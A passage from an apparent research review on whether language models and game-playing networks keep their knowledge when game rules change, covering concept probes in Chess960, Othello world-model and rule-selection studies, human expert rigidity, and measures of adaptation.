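The size of the increase is hard to interpret. An error of 2,500 is worth 25 pawns, or nearly three queens, so a few absurd answers may account for much of the average. Endgames without pawns are also unusual, and GPT-5.1 may evaluate them badly even on an unrotated board. The clearest measure of consistency is how much a model's scores differ between the four orientations of one position. Song and colleagues' criteria use this measure, and count a difference of more than 100 as a failure if the model also changes which side it rates as ahead.

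The left-right mirror test has a flaw when either player can still castle. Song and colleagues swap kingside and queenside castling rights and treat the two boards as equivalent. But mirroring moves the king from e1 to d1, and standard chess doesn't allow castling from there, so a model could be right to score the two boards differently.

GPT-5.1's earlier accuracy also wasn't very good. Its average error of 362 is more than the value of a knight or bishop, though Song and colleagues describe its accuracy as near-optimal. The test is therefore weak evidence about whether a model that understands ordinary positions well would lose that understanding on a rotated board.

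### Newer models

The atomic results may already be out of date, because models have improved very quickly at games with unfamiliar rules. Pleiss and colleagues note that leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, when it came out in 2026. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra now scores 62.7% when it can carry its own notes through a game, and 99.9% in a setup that also preserves its earlier reasoning.

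Those games require a model to discover the rules, which is in some ways harder than reading them. But the model has no habits from a familiar version to overcome, so even a near-perfect score is only indirect evidence of how Astra would play atomic chess. Running Astra on Co and Konuganti's 200 positions would be a better test, especially with a count of how often it still plays a move after refuting it.

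## Do the chess concepts read from a network survive a change of variant?

If a model refutes a move and then plays it, its moves may not reflect everything it has learned. Researchers look for such knowledge in a chess network by training probes on its internal activity. If the network has a general concept of a knight outpost, for example, a probe trained on ordinary chess might also detect outposts in Chess960, where the pieces start in shuffled positions.

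A knight has an outpost when it stands on an advanced square where one of its own pawns protects it and no enemy pawn can chase it away. To build a probe for outposts, a researcher runs positions with and without them through the network and records the activity at one layer as a list of numbers, *z*. Training then finds a list of weights *w*, one for each number, and a constant *b*, so that

w · z + b

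is usually positive when there is an outpost and negative when there isn't. The weights define a direction in the network's activity, and moving the activity in that direction raises the probe's score. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new positions.

A probe is a trained classifier, so it can learn a correlate of the concept, as the agent in the corridor can. If its accuracy falls in a new variant, the problem may be in the probe rather than the network.

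### Early probes in chess and Hex

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Many human concepts were easier to read from the network's inner layers than from its input, so it had done some relevant computation. Piece count was an exception, because a probe could read it straight from the input. McGrath and colleagues warn that a probe can't distinguish a concept from something that regularly accompanies it.

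Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, added tests of whether an agent uses the concepts that probes read from its network. They studied an AlphaZero-style agent that plays Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of a board of hexagons. One of their nine concepts is the bridge, two stones of the same player with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can fill the other and connect the stones.

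They trained each probe on 2,500 boards. For the bridge and similar patterns, they also built 100 boards on which the agent would lose unless it answered an attack with the right move. By the end of training, the agent could win with every pattern that favours its owner, but it still wasted moves on "dead" cells, which can't affect the result, in 25% of the tests.

The agent's play improved before the probes' accuracy did. Lovering and colleagues think that the agent's search, which tries out possible continuations, discovered the patterns first and that the network learned them later. They didn't check whether the agent made mistakes on the boards where a probe failed, so they didn't show that the agent's moves depend on what the probes read.

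Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, trained agents on 4×5 and 6×6 chess boards and found two more reasons to be cautious about probe results. In the 6×6 network, probes could detect a material advantage and an available checkmate before training began, probably because a network with random weights still passes on much of its input. Detecting a concept therefore doesn't show that the network learned it. The 4×5 agent learned to play almost perfectly, even though a probe could barely tell from its activity whether it was in check.

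### Six concepts in standard chess and Chess960

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes still work when the variant changes. They used the larger network from Ruoss and colleagues, which plays standard chess at grandmaster level.

The standard chess positions came from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of 1,500 positions for testing chess programs. Lichess lists them as 15 themes of 100 each, so the six themes in the study cover about 600. For Chess960, players rated above 2200 annotated 240 positions from high-level games, 40 for each concept.

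The study used three kinds of probe on layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the network's 18:

- A concept vector is a direction along which positions with the concept should score higher than positions without it. Training pushes most of its weights to zero.
- Logistic regression uses a similar weighted sum but adds a threshold, so it gives a yes or no answer for each position.
- A small neural network combines the activity for the whole input. The other two use only the activity at the end of the input.

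The table shows the accuracy of the concept vectors for each theme, followed by the average over the six themes for each kind of probe.

| | Train and test on standard chess | Train on standard, test on Chess960 | Train and test on both | Train and test on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a, b or c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 82.7% | 74.2% |
| Advancing the f, g or h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 83.9% | 68.7% |
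| Centre control | 77.2% | 72.9% | 82.8% | 74.6% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 82.2% | 72.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 78.3% | 65.6% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 86.9% | 76.5% |
| Average, concept vectors | 82.1% | 73.9% | 82.8% | 72.0% |
| Average, logistic regression | 76.5% | 69.3% | 75.4% | 65.3% |
| Average, neural probe | 62.5% | 55.1% | 64.1% | 59.5% |

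Lomasov and colleagues describe a 10–20% drop in accuracy when probes trained on standard chess are tested on Chess960, and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract understanding. But the drops in their results are smaller. With concept vectors, accuracy fell from 83.60% to 72.36% for knight outposts and from 77.19% to 72.91% for centre control. Across all 18 combinations of theme and probe, accuracy fell by 1.45 to 11.68 percentage points, with an average of 7.6, and only four drops reached 10 points. Relative to the original accuracy, the drops range from 2% to 15%.

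The fall is probably real, since all 18 results go in the same direction. But the results for individual themes are very uncertain. If a test uses the 40 Chess960 positions with a concept and 40 without, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 5 points. The fall of 4.28 points for centre control could easily be chance.

### Did the network memorise patterns?

A probe's accuracy can fall in a new variant even if the network detects the concept as well as before. Suppose that one unit in the network responds to outposts and is right 80% of the time in both standard chess and Chess960. Another responds to a pawn formation that often accompanies outposts in standard chess, and it predicts outposts correctly 84% of the time there but only 72% of the time in Chess960. A probe trained to use few units may put nearly all its weight on the second. Its accuracy then falls by 12 points in Chess960,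 although the first unit is just as reliable there. A probe can easily rely on the wrong unit when it has about 100 examples of a concept and 1,024 units to choose from.

The results for probes trained on both games suggest that something like this happened. If the concept vectors had still been 82.1% accurate on standard positions and 73.9% accurate on Chess960 positions, their combined accuracy would have been about 79.8%. It was 82.8%, higher than for standard chess alone. The extra training data may account for some of the improvement, and the study doesn't report the two games separately. But the result would be hard to explain if the network lost these concepts in Chess960.

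The neural probe did better on all six themes when trained only on Chess960 than when trained on standard chess, which suggests that its earlier fall was partly a failure to transfer. Logistic regression did worse on all six. Lomasov and colleagues suggest that Chess960 positions are harder for the network to interpret. But the study used five-fold cross-validation, so each Chess960 probe learned from only about 32 examples of its concept, compared with about 80 in standard chess. However, in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, who developed the concept-vector method, needed few examples to find the suite's themes in AlphaZero.

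The labels are a bigger problem, because they partly describe the best move, not just the position. In the forum post *STS (v3.0)*, "swami", a creator of the suite, lists what the answers to the knight positions have in common, including a knight move that occupies or controls the centre. In *STS (v12.0)*, Swaminathan (2010) describes "centre control" as moving a piece, usually a queen, rook, bishop or knight, to the centre, and excludes pawn moves.

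The network's input is a position followed by a candidate move, and the study recorded the activity for the move the network chose. A probe could therefore identify many "knight outpost" positions just by detecting that a knight is moving to the centre. Consistent with this, all three kinds of probe did best in standard chess on the four themes named after knights or pawns, and worst on centre control and open files, where several kinds of piece could make the key move.

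If the probes mostly read the type of move, their accuracy could fall in Chess960 for two fairly uninteresting reasons. The network may choose the thematic move less often because it plays that variant worse. The experts who annotated the Chess960 positions may also have labelled what they saw on the board rather than the type of move that works best. To separate the effect of the variant from that of the labels, the same experts could annotate new standard chess positions.

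Memorised openings probably do not explain the probes' success in standard chess, since the test suite consists of middlegames and endgames. But the opening affects where the pawns and pieces stand later, so standard and Chess960 middlegames may still look different.

### Do the concepts fade in deeper layers?

The probes' accuracy also fell with depth, from about 70–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15. Lomasov and colleagues infer that the early layers represent human-like concepts and that the layers closer to the move output represent increasingly "alien" ones.

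McGrath and colleagues saw similar declines for some concepts in AlphaZero, including threats and the balance of material. They suggest that the network either uses the information and then discards it, or encodes it in a way that a linear probe can't read. Under either explanation, the declines don't show that the network chooses its move without the concept.

The network has had little chance to work out strategy by layer 2, but that layer should still contain a fairly direct record of the board and the candidate move, which could explain the probes' high accuracy near the input. If the probes mostly use this record, their accuracy should fall as later layers replace it with an estimate of how good the move is.

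The decline isn't inevitable in strong chess networks either. Schut and colleagues' concept vectors for the suite's themes ranked 90–92% of test pairs correctly in AlphaZero's late layers. But AlphaZero is a different kind of network from the one Lomasov and colleagues studied, and Schut and colleagues' probes usually had access to far more of the network's activity, so this doesn't show that the concepts survive in Lomasov and colleagues' network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) avoids probes by working out which move another chess network would choose at each layer. The concepts that those moves favour change mostly smoothly in the last layers.

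The neural probe can't settle the question. Its input includes everything the linear probes receive, yet it was 12 to 21 points less accurate in standard chess. Its low accuracy therefore reflects a weakness in the probe or its training, not a lack of information.

### Control labels and a baseline from the board

A probe may score well because it computes the answer itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking this by training a second probe on arbitrary labels. The difference is the probe's *selectivity*, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines as

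selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels.

In the review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) notes that linear probes tend to have higher selectivity than more complex ones, and that probes can extract a lot of information even from random features. Lomasov and colleagues report no control labels, so the selectivity of their probes is unknown.

However, giving each chess position a random label would be a poor control. In Hewitt and Liang's task, each word kept the same label whenever it appeared, so a probe could memorise the labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a probe can do no better on such a task than memorise the words it has seen and guess the rest. Full chess positions rarely repeat, so a probe would have to guess on nearly every new one. Hammersborg and Strümke found that probes for random labels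 did no better than chance in any layer. Random labels are a useful check for errors in the experiment, but they don't show how much of a real concept a probe could compute for itself.

The Hex study used a better control. Lovering and colleagues rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, then trained probes to find the original concepts in the network's activity on the scrambled boards. These boards contain the same information as the originals but make no sense as Hex positions.

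For chess, a researcher could also invent a pointless but consistent concept, such as "there is a piece on b3 or g6, but not both". If a probe can detect this as easily as outposts, the layer probably contains enough information about the board for the probe to compute many simple properties itself, even if the network does not compute them.

To test whether a fall in a probe's accuracy in Chess960 has anything to do with the network, the researcher can train the same kind of probe on the list of pieces and squares, adding the chosen move if the main probe has access to it. Suppose the network probe's accuracy falls by 8 points in Chess960. If the board probe's accuracy also falls by 8 points, differences between the standard and Chess960 positions or labels are enough to explain the result. If it falls by only 2, the network's representation is a more likely cause.

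### Training on several variants

Chess960 is convenient for this because a program can apply the same definition of an outpost to thousands of positions from any starting arrangement. Researchers could train a probe on several hundred arrangements and test it on the others, including the standard one. Training on so many arrangements would make it hard for the probe to rely on patterns specific to one opening, and success would show that a single direction works across variants.

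If a probe trained on one arrangement fails on another but a new probe works there, the network has probably encoded the concept differently. If new probes also fail despite plenty of data, the information may be missing or too complex for a linear probe. Comparing probes on identical inputs also helps. Chawla and colleagues found that, on some move sequences, probes for the standard Othello board were about 99% accurate while probes for one variant's board were only about 67% accurate. This difference is much better evidence that the network had lost the variant's board than the low accuracy alone.

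### Does the network use what the probe reads?

Even a probe that works in every variant may pick up information that doesn't affect the network's moves. Balogh and Jelasity trained some of their chess networks to output the board position while learning to predict moves, but this hardly improved the legality of their moves. In the last layer, the changes that would have improved the board output were almost unrelated to those that would have improved move prediction.

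In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) combine probes with interventions to study Maia-2, a network that imitates human players of a given rating. They vary only the rating for each position, so neither the board nor the correct labels can explain a difference in the results. They chose positions where the network blunders when imitating weak players but finds the best move when imitating strong ones.

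A program labelled the positions for 172 concepts, such as threats to particular pieces. The probes were about 96% accurate on average, and a typical concept's accuracy varied by about half a percentage point between ratings. Probes trained at one rating also worked well at the others. But the network chose the best move 14.4% of the time at ratings below 1200 and 89.4% of the time at ratings from 1800 to 1999.

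Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which converts the internal activity into moves, making a separate version for each of 71 concepts. At the lowest ratings, the network then found the best move 82.8% of the time. It still reached 80.0% when the new layer was trained only on activity at the highest rating. The new layers usually hurt the network's play on positions involving other concepts, so they didn't simply make it better at chess in general.

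This shows that the activity at low ratings contained enough information to choose good moves. It doesn't show that the original network used the concepts, since retraining taught it a new way to choose. Another experiment left the final layer unchanged and amplified internal features associated with each concept. This raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 42.7%, while amplifying randomly chosen features gave 16.3%. The probes' average accuracy barely changed.

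Jiao and colleagues' approach would also work for Chess960, though they didn't change the rules or the starting position themselves. A researcher could find the direction for outposts in standard chess, amplify it in Chess960 positions where a knight can reach an outpost, and see whether the network chooses that move more often. Schut and colleagues have shown that amplifying concept vectors helps AlphaZero solve the suite's puzzles in standard chess.

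The comparison would need random directions of the same strength, because a large edit can push a network into a state it never reaches in play and make its output incoherent, as McGrath and colleagues point out. If the outpost direction worked and the random ones didn't, the network would be using at least part of the same concept in both games, even if the probe had become less accurate.

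## How does one network represent two sets of rules?

Researchers have run an experiment much like this in Othello. They found directions in a network's activity under one set of rules and used them to change its play under another.

Othello starts with four discs in the centre of an 8×8 board. Players take turns placing a disc, and each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A written list of moves gives only the squares, so a reader has to work out the colours.

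### A board learned from lists of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an 8-layer transformer on 20 million lists of random legal moves, without showing it a board or any rules. On new games, its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% for another network whose training data excluded one of the four possible opening moves and all the games that followed from it.

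The best probes, which were small neural networks, read the board from the network's activity and got 1.7% of squares wrong. To find out whether the network used this board, the researchers edited its activity so that the probe read one disc as the other colour. They then compared the network's most probable moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each move wrongly included or left out as an error. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could produce.

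Linear probes had failed in this study, getting more than 20% of squares wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) traced this to the labels. The network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than its color. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe was right 99.6% of the time, and adding a probe's direction to the network's activity edited its representation of the board as well as the older method did.

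Some of this accuracy is possible without tracking changes of colour. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a predictor that used only who had played on each square and when, and it got about 81% of squares right. A linear probe on the network's activity got 99%, closing 92% of the gap between the predictor and perfect accuracy, so the network must have computed most of the colour changes. With the old black and white labels, the linear probe scored only 74%, less than the predictor.

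### A board or a collection of local rules?

In 2024, a group of student researchers studied how the network works out the board and found many narrow rules tied to particular squares. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (Mitchell, 2025) describes one of them. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This is sometimes wrong, but other neurons usually correct it. Mitchell argues that such a "bag of heuristics" can predict moves accurately and still be too specific to adapt to, say, a 10×10 board.

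In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea more systematically. They tried to predict each neuron's activity with a short decision tree based on the board and the last move. In layer 5, this worked well for 913 of 2,048 neurons. They then switched off the neurons that, according to the trees, respond when a move is legal along one particular line. When the move was legal only along that line, the probability the network gave it fell below 1% of the original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when it was legal along a different line. These figures leave out squares near the centre, where the effect was weaker. The neurons evidently do what the trees describe, but the network has other ways of finding the same moves.

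In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) found less support for the local rules. Maar looked for neurons that changed the colour of particular lines of discs, then kept only those relevant to the current move and replaced the rest with their average activity. If these neurons were responsible for the changes, the network should still have changed the right discs. In most layers, it did no better than when all the neurons were replaced. Maar calls this mild evidence against the heuristics reading, since the experiment covered only one set of rules and may have contained a bug.

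The local rules and the edits are compatible, because the rules describe how the network computes the board and the edits show how it then uses the board. A person follows an Othello game by updating the board after every move. Nanda and colleagues point out that an 8-layer transformer can't do this for 60 moves, because it would need about as many layers as moves. It has to use some kind of shortcut. Nanda and colleagues also found that from about move 30, the network sometimes identifies all the legal moves before it has the whole board right, although edits to the board still change its moves. In their 2025 paper on world models, Li and colleagues accept that a network can combine a world model with brittle heuristics, in which case the world model explains only part of its behaviour.

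The training data also matters. Li and Hopkins's team trained another network on about 112,000 championship games, and its top choice of move was illegal 5.17% of the time. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that, in later tests, this network could predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. The network therefore doesn't have a fully reliable representation of the board, regardless of what a probe can read from it.

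Mitchell's 10×10 board illustrates well what an abstract model should handle, but this network can't be tested on it because it has no labels for the extra squares. Changing a rule on the same board is more practical.

### Four games on the same board

*MetaOthello*, by Chawla, Hall and Lovato, defines a game by its starting board, a legality rule that turns any board into a list of legal moves, and an update rule that turns a board and a move into the next board. The paper calls ordinary Othello "Classic".

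| Game | Starting board | Legal moves | What happens to trapped discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Four discs in the centre | Must trap a line of discs | All change colour |
| NoMidFlip | Same | Same | Only the two at the ends of the line change colour |
| DelFlank | Discs spread out | Must be next to one of the player's own discs | They leave the board |
| Iago | Same as Classic | Same as Classic | Same as Classic, but the squares have scrambled names |

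NoMidFlip and Classic differ only when a move traps at least three discs in a line. Suppose a row has a black disc, then three white discs, then two empty squares, and Black plays on the first empty square. In Classic, all three white discs turn black. In NoMidFlip, the middle one stays white, so White can play on the other empty square and trap two black discs. White can't make that capture along the row in Classic.

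Chawla and colleagues trained some networks on one game and others on an equal mixture of two, with 20 million games of each. The input contains only the moves, with no label for which game is being played. Many move sequences are legal in both games but lead to different boards.

### Scoring a network that can't be sure of the game

When a sequence *s* could come from either game, the best prediction for the next move *x* weights the two games by their probabilities:

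P(x | s) = P(game 1 | s) · P(x | s, game 1) + P(game 2 | s) · P(x | s, game 2).

All games in the data consist of random moves, so each legal move in a game is equally likely. Suppose both games are equally probable, Classic allows eight moves, and NoMidFlip allows the same eight plus two more. The network should then give each shared move a probability of 11.25% and each extra move 5%.

To measure how close a network comes to this, Chawla and colleagues use

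α = 1 − D(P‖Q) / D(P‖U), where D(P‖Q) = Σ<sub>x</sub> P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x)).

P is the best prediction, Q is the network's prediction, and U gives the same probability to all 65 possible moves, including a pass. D measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. A perfect network scores 1, random guessing scores 0, and a network that confidently predicts the wrong moves gets a negative score. Dividing by D(P‖U) makes scores comparable between games with many legal moves and games with few.

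Every network scored above 0.98. Learning a second game lowered scores very little. The score for Classic was 0.995 for the network trained on it alone and 0.991 for the one that also learned NoMidFlip.

However, these scores don't show that a mixed network weighs the two games properly. The games overlap so much that a network can be wrong about which one it is playing and score almost as high. In the example with ten moves, a network that ignored Classic and gave every move 10% would still score about 0.98.

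### Editing one game with another game's probe

For each game, Chawla and colleagues trained linear probes to read whether each square is "mine", "yours" or "empty". A probe has a direction for each of the 192 pairs of square and label. The *cosine similarity* of two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

In the network trained on Classic and NoMidFlip, the two games' directions had a similarity of about 0.95 in the early and late layers. For Classic and DelFlank, it was about 0.67.

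They then edited the board in one game with the probe from the other. For example, to turn a disc from "yours" to "mine" in a DelFlank game, they added the Classic direction for "mine" on that square to the network's activity at every layer. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board almost as accurately as with the DelFlank probe. This is good evidence that the network has a board representation it uses for both games.

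The evidence for DelFlank is weaker than it looks because the edits were strong. When two directions have a similarity of 0.67, a push along one also moves two-thirds as far along the other, and the researchers repeated the push in all eight layers. They acknowledge that this may be more than necessary. Weaker edits in a single layer would better test how closely the two games' boards match.

Not every variant produces an editable board, either. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained separate networks on standard Othello and three simpler variants. Probes could read the board in all of the networks, but each simplification made edits less effective. In one variant, discs never change colour and each square always ends up with the same colour of disc, so a probe can read the "board" just from which squares are full, and the network gains little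 from tracking colours. But edits also worked much less well in a variant where the legal moves still depended on the whole board.

DelFlank has a simpler legality rule than Classic too. The mixed network's board may therefore be easy to edit in DelFlank partly because the network also learned Classic. Repeating the edits on a network trained only on DelFlank would help show whether this is true.

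### One rotation between two notations

Iago is Classic with different names for the squares. In the network trained on both, the similarity between the two games' probe directions was only 0.03, the same as for random directions. From this result alone, a researcher could have concluded that the network had learned two unrelated boards.

But two maps can be identical even if one is turned sideways. Chawla and colleagues looked for the rotation, with reflections also allowed, that best lines up one game's directions with the other's without stretching or squeezing them. After this alignment, the similarity was 0.98.

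Random probes reached 0.68 after the same procedure. A rotation in the network's 512-dimensional activity space has a lot of freedom to fit 192 directions, so alignment makes almost any two sets of directions look fairly similar. The 0.98 should therefore be compared with 0.68, not 0.03. Classic and DelFlank reached more than 0.90 in most layers after alignment, which is also above chance but less striking given this baseline.

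The researchers fitted and scored this rotation on the same probe directions, so they also ran a stricter test. They recorded the network's activity on matching Classic and Iago games and fitted a single rotation from Classic to Iago activity across all layers and moves. They then gave the network new Classic games, rotated its activity at one layer, and checked whether the network predicted the corresponding moves in Iago's notation.

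The rotation worked almost perfectly when applied at any of the first seven layers. Without it, the score was −2.9. At layer 8, the rotation worked for the first prediction but became less effective as the game went on, probably because no later layers were left to process the rotated activity.

This is a very good result for the idea that the network learned the structure of the game separately from the names of the squares. It is also an actual case of what may have happened with the Chess960 probes: the old directions no longer fit, but the network still represents the board. (No single rotation need connect standard chess and Chess960, though.)

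### How the network selects the rules

Classic and NoMidFlip don't fully share a board representation, which partly explains why the network's predictions differ between them. The more often a square has different contents in the two games, the more its probe directions differ. By layer 8, this frequency accounts for 95% of the variation across squares in how similar the directions are. The directions for "empty" are nearly identical, because in both games a square stays full once someone has played on it.

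The network also estimates which game the moves come from. Even in a network trained only on ordinary Othello, Cao and colleagues could tell from the activity whether an illegal move had used an occupied square, trapped no discs or come out of turn. When a network is trained on two games, a move that is illegal in one proves that the other is being played. In the Classic and NoMidFlip network, a probe could read the probability of each game with about 90% accuracy from layer 5 onwards. In layers 1 to 4, it did no better than a probe given only the list of moves.

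Each layer of a transformer has two parts. Its *attention heads* bring in information from earlier moves, and its *MLP*, a small neural network, then processes the result. Chawla and colleagues measured how strongly the activity favoured the correct game before and after each part, and switched parts off to see which ones mattered. They found a short route:

1. The layer-4 MLP marks the squares where the two games disagree. On those squares, its output points towards the contents that are right for the current game. On other squares, this part of its output is close to zero.
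2. One attention head in layer 5 passes the signal on. Switching it off reduced the preference for the correct game by 1.77, compared with 0.17 for the next most important head in that layer. (Switching off the layer-4 MLP reduced it by 3.97.)
3. The layer-5 MLP processes the signal further, and later layers use it to predict moves.

To test whether this circuit selects the rules, the researchers took sequences that were legal in both games and looked only at next moves that were legal in exactly one. Before steering, moves legal only in Classic had 0.48 of the probability on these moves. Steering the circuit towards Classic raised their share to 0.68, and steering it towards NoMidFlip reduced it to 0.01. Steering the second most important layer-5 head made no difference.

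The circuit therefore causally affects which rules the network applies, but steering works better towards NoMidFlip than towards Classic. The network almost completely stopped predicting moves legal only in Classic when steered towards NoMidFlip, but it still gave NoMidFlip moves nearly a third of the probability when steered towards Classic.

Steering probably doesn't work by replacing one board with another. In a related experiment, the researchers added the direction for "this is NoMidFlip" at layer 5. The network predicted more NoMidFlip moves, but the NoMidFlip board that a probe could read from later layers hardly changed, even on squares where the two games' boards differ.

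They also removed the circuit. The total probability on legal moves fell only from 0.999 to 0.964, but the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115.

The increase in wrong-game moves is only about a third of the fall in legality, so most of the lost probability must have gone to moves that are illegal in both games. Removing the circuit evidently caused some general damage as well as making the network confuse the two games. The steering results are better evidence of what the circuit does, because steering pushed the predictions towards one game or the other depending on the direction of steering.

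### When one game is much more likely

It rarely takes long to tell whether a game is Classic or DelFlank. DelFlank usually allows many more moves, so a random DelFlank game will probably soon include one that is illegal in Classic. Suppose DelFlank allows 24 moves on every turn and Classic allows eight. Each move that is legal in both then triples the odds that the game is Classic, so ten such moves multiply the odds by about 59,000.

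Chawla and colleagues estimate that of the 20 million DelFlank games in training, about 19,500 were still legal in Classic at move 5, about 19 at move 10, and at most one after move 12. So when a longer sequence is legal in both games, the best policy is to predict as if the game were Classic.

The mixed network does this, and its representation of the other board gets worse. These are the sequences on which the DelFlank probes did much worse than the Classic ones. Part of the difference may arise because the DelFlank probes were trained on ordinary DelFlank games, which look very different from these sequences.

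This network also chooses between the rule sets at an earlier layer than the NoMidFlip network does. Steering towards DelFlank at layer 5 had essentially no effect, but steering at layer 2 or 3 made the network predict many more DelFlank moves. Steering at layer 2 also raised the accuracy of the DelFlank probe from 67.1% to 77.4%, so the network could still recover some of that board. A researcher who looked only at layer 5, where the NoMidFlip switch was, would have wrongly concluded that this network had no switch.

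### Testing where the rules conflict

Researchers can learn little about a network's concepts, or about how it handles conflicts between two sets of rules, from positions where the rules agree. A researcher who removed the rule-selection circuit and checked only whether the network's moves were legal could have dismissed the circuit as unimportant. The damage is much clearer from the moves that are legal only in the wrong game.

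If edits made with a Classic probe work on a NoMidFlip board, on squares that have the same contents in both games, this shows that the games share a representation of those squares. It doesn't show that the network would confuse the two games, or that it has no mechanism for telling them apart. To look for such a mechanism, the researcher needs sequences that are legal in both games but lead to different legal moves, as in the row with three white discs. These sequences serve the same purpose as the atomic chess positions where a good move in standard chess is a blunder.

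MetaOthello is unusually well suited to this question because the researchers can calculate the correct board under each game, the probability of each game and the best prediction. But they tested only one size of network, trained each network once, and always used equal mixtures of two games. If NoMidFlip had made up 1% of the training data instead of half, the network might have treated ambiguous sequences as Classic and represented the other board less accurately, as it did with DelFlank.

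These networks were trained on millions of games under both sets of rules. Steering a network to NoMidFlip therefore switches it to rules it had already learned, and doesn't show that it can adapt to a new one. Training only on Classic would not have rewarded a network for developing a circuit to tell the games apart. Given a NoMidFlip game without further training, such a network would probably get the board wrong the first time a player trapped three discs in a line. Fine-tuning it on the new rule would test more directly how much of what it learned from Classic it can reuse.

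## How quickly do people and networks adapt to new rules?

A network trained only on ordinary Othello may misread its first NoMidFlip board. It might play correctly after ten more games, or it might need as many games as a network that had never seen Othello. The first failure looks the same in both cases, so researchers also need to measure how quickly a player recovers.

Understanding the old game should help a player immediately if it has read the new rule, and should leave it with less to relearn if it hasn't. Studies of human experts suggest that old habits can prevent both benefits.

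### Experts and their habits

In 1989, the psychologists Frensch and Sternberg had bridge experts and novices play against a computer under modified rules. Some changes affected only how the game looked, while others affected its structure. *Expertise as mental set* gives a new bidding procedure as an example of a structural change. The structural changes gave experts more trouble than novices, while the novices had more trouble with the surface changes. But the experts still played the modified game better than the novices. A researcher who measured only how much each group's play got worse could wrongly conclude that the novices understood bridge better.

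Habits can also interfere when people have just read the new rule. According to *Expertise as mental set*, Marchant and colleagues found in 1991 that expert accountants were less likely than novices to correctly apply a tax law that ruled out some standard deductions. Language models behave similarly in atomic chess.

In *Inflexibility of Experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) object that changing the rules of bridge creates a new game, in which bridge experts are no longer experts. They tested chess players without changing any rules. Each player saw a position with two ways to force checkmate, a famous pattern called the smothered mate, which took five moves, and a less familiar mate in three. The players had unlimited time and knew to look for the shortest win.

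All the grandmasters found the three-move mate, but only 50% of international masters, 18% of masters and no candidate masters did. When the researchers moved one bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked, all the players who had failed found the three-move mate. Judging by the results of weaker players who saw only the second version, the familiar solution had lowered the experts' performance to that of players about three standard deviations below them.

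The players thought aloud as they worked. They all noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Those who failed spent about as long looking as those who succeeded, usually between 7 and 10 seconds.

The players who failed had already studied almost the same position, which may have helped them the second time. But Bilalić and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Saariluoma avoided this problem by using separate groups. Only 11% of the answers were the best one when a familiar solution was available, while 69% of players found the best one when it wasn't.

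A first failure can therefore be very weak evidence against having a concept. All the masters could find the three-move mate, but 82% missed it when the smothered mate was available. If a player who didn't know the idea would always miss it, a master's failure favours "doesn't know it" over "knows it" by only about 1.2 to 1 (1/0.82). A failure on the second version would be much stronger evidence, because every expert solved it.

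Researchers could use the same design for networks. In atomic chess, they could pair each position that has a tempting but disastrous capture with a version where that capture isn't available. A model that finds the best move only in the second version probably fails in the first because of habit rather than difficulty with the rule.

Habits also make it harder to compare people with networks. The people who played the HackAtari variants, for example, had far less time to form habits than the agents did.

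### Three measures of adaptation

Let S(*n*) be an agent's score under the new rules after *n* games of practice with them, and F(*n*) the score of a fresh learner, an agent of the same type that starts with no training. Three measures are useful:

- The *initial drop* is the agent's score under the old rules minus S(0).
- The *examples needed to recover* are the smallest *n* for which S(*n*) reaches some target.
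- The *gain over a fresh learner* is S(*n*) − F(*n*).

Suppose agents A and B both score 90 under the old rules and 30 right after the rules change. The best possible score is still 90. Agent A halves its distance from 90 every 10 games, and agent B every 100 games. A fresh learner starts at 0 and halves its distance from 90 every 50 games.

| | At once | After 20 games | After 100 games | After 200 games | Games needed to reach 85 |
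|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30 | 75 | 90 | 90 | 36 |
| Agent B | 30 | 38 | 60 | 75 | 359 |
| Fresh learner | 0 | 22 | 68 | 84 | 209 |

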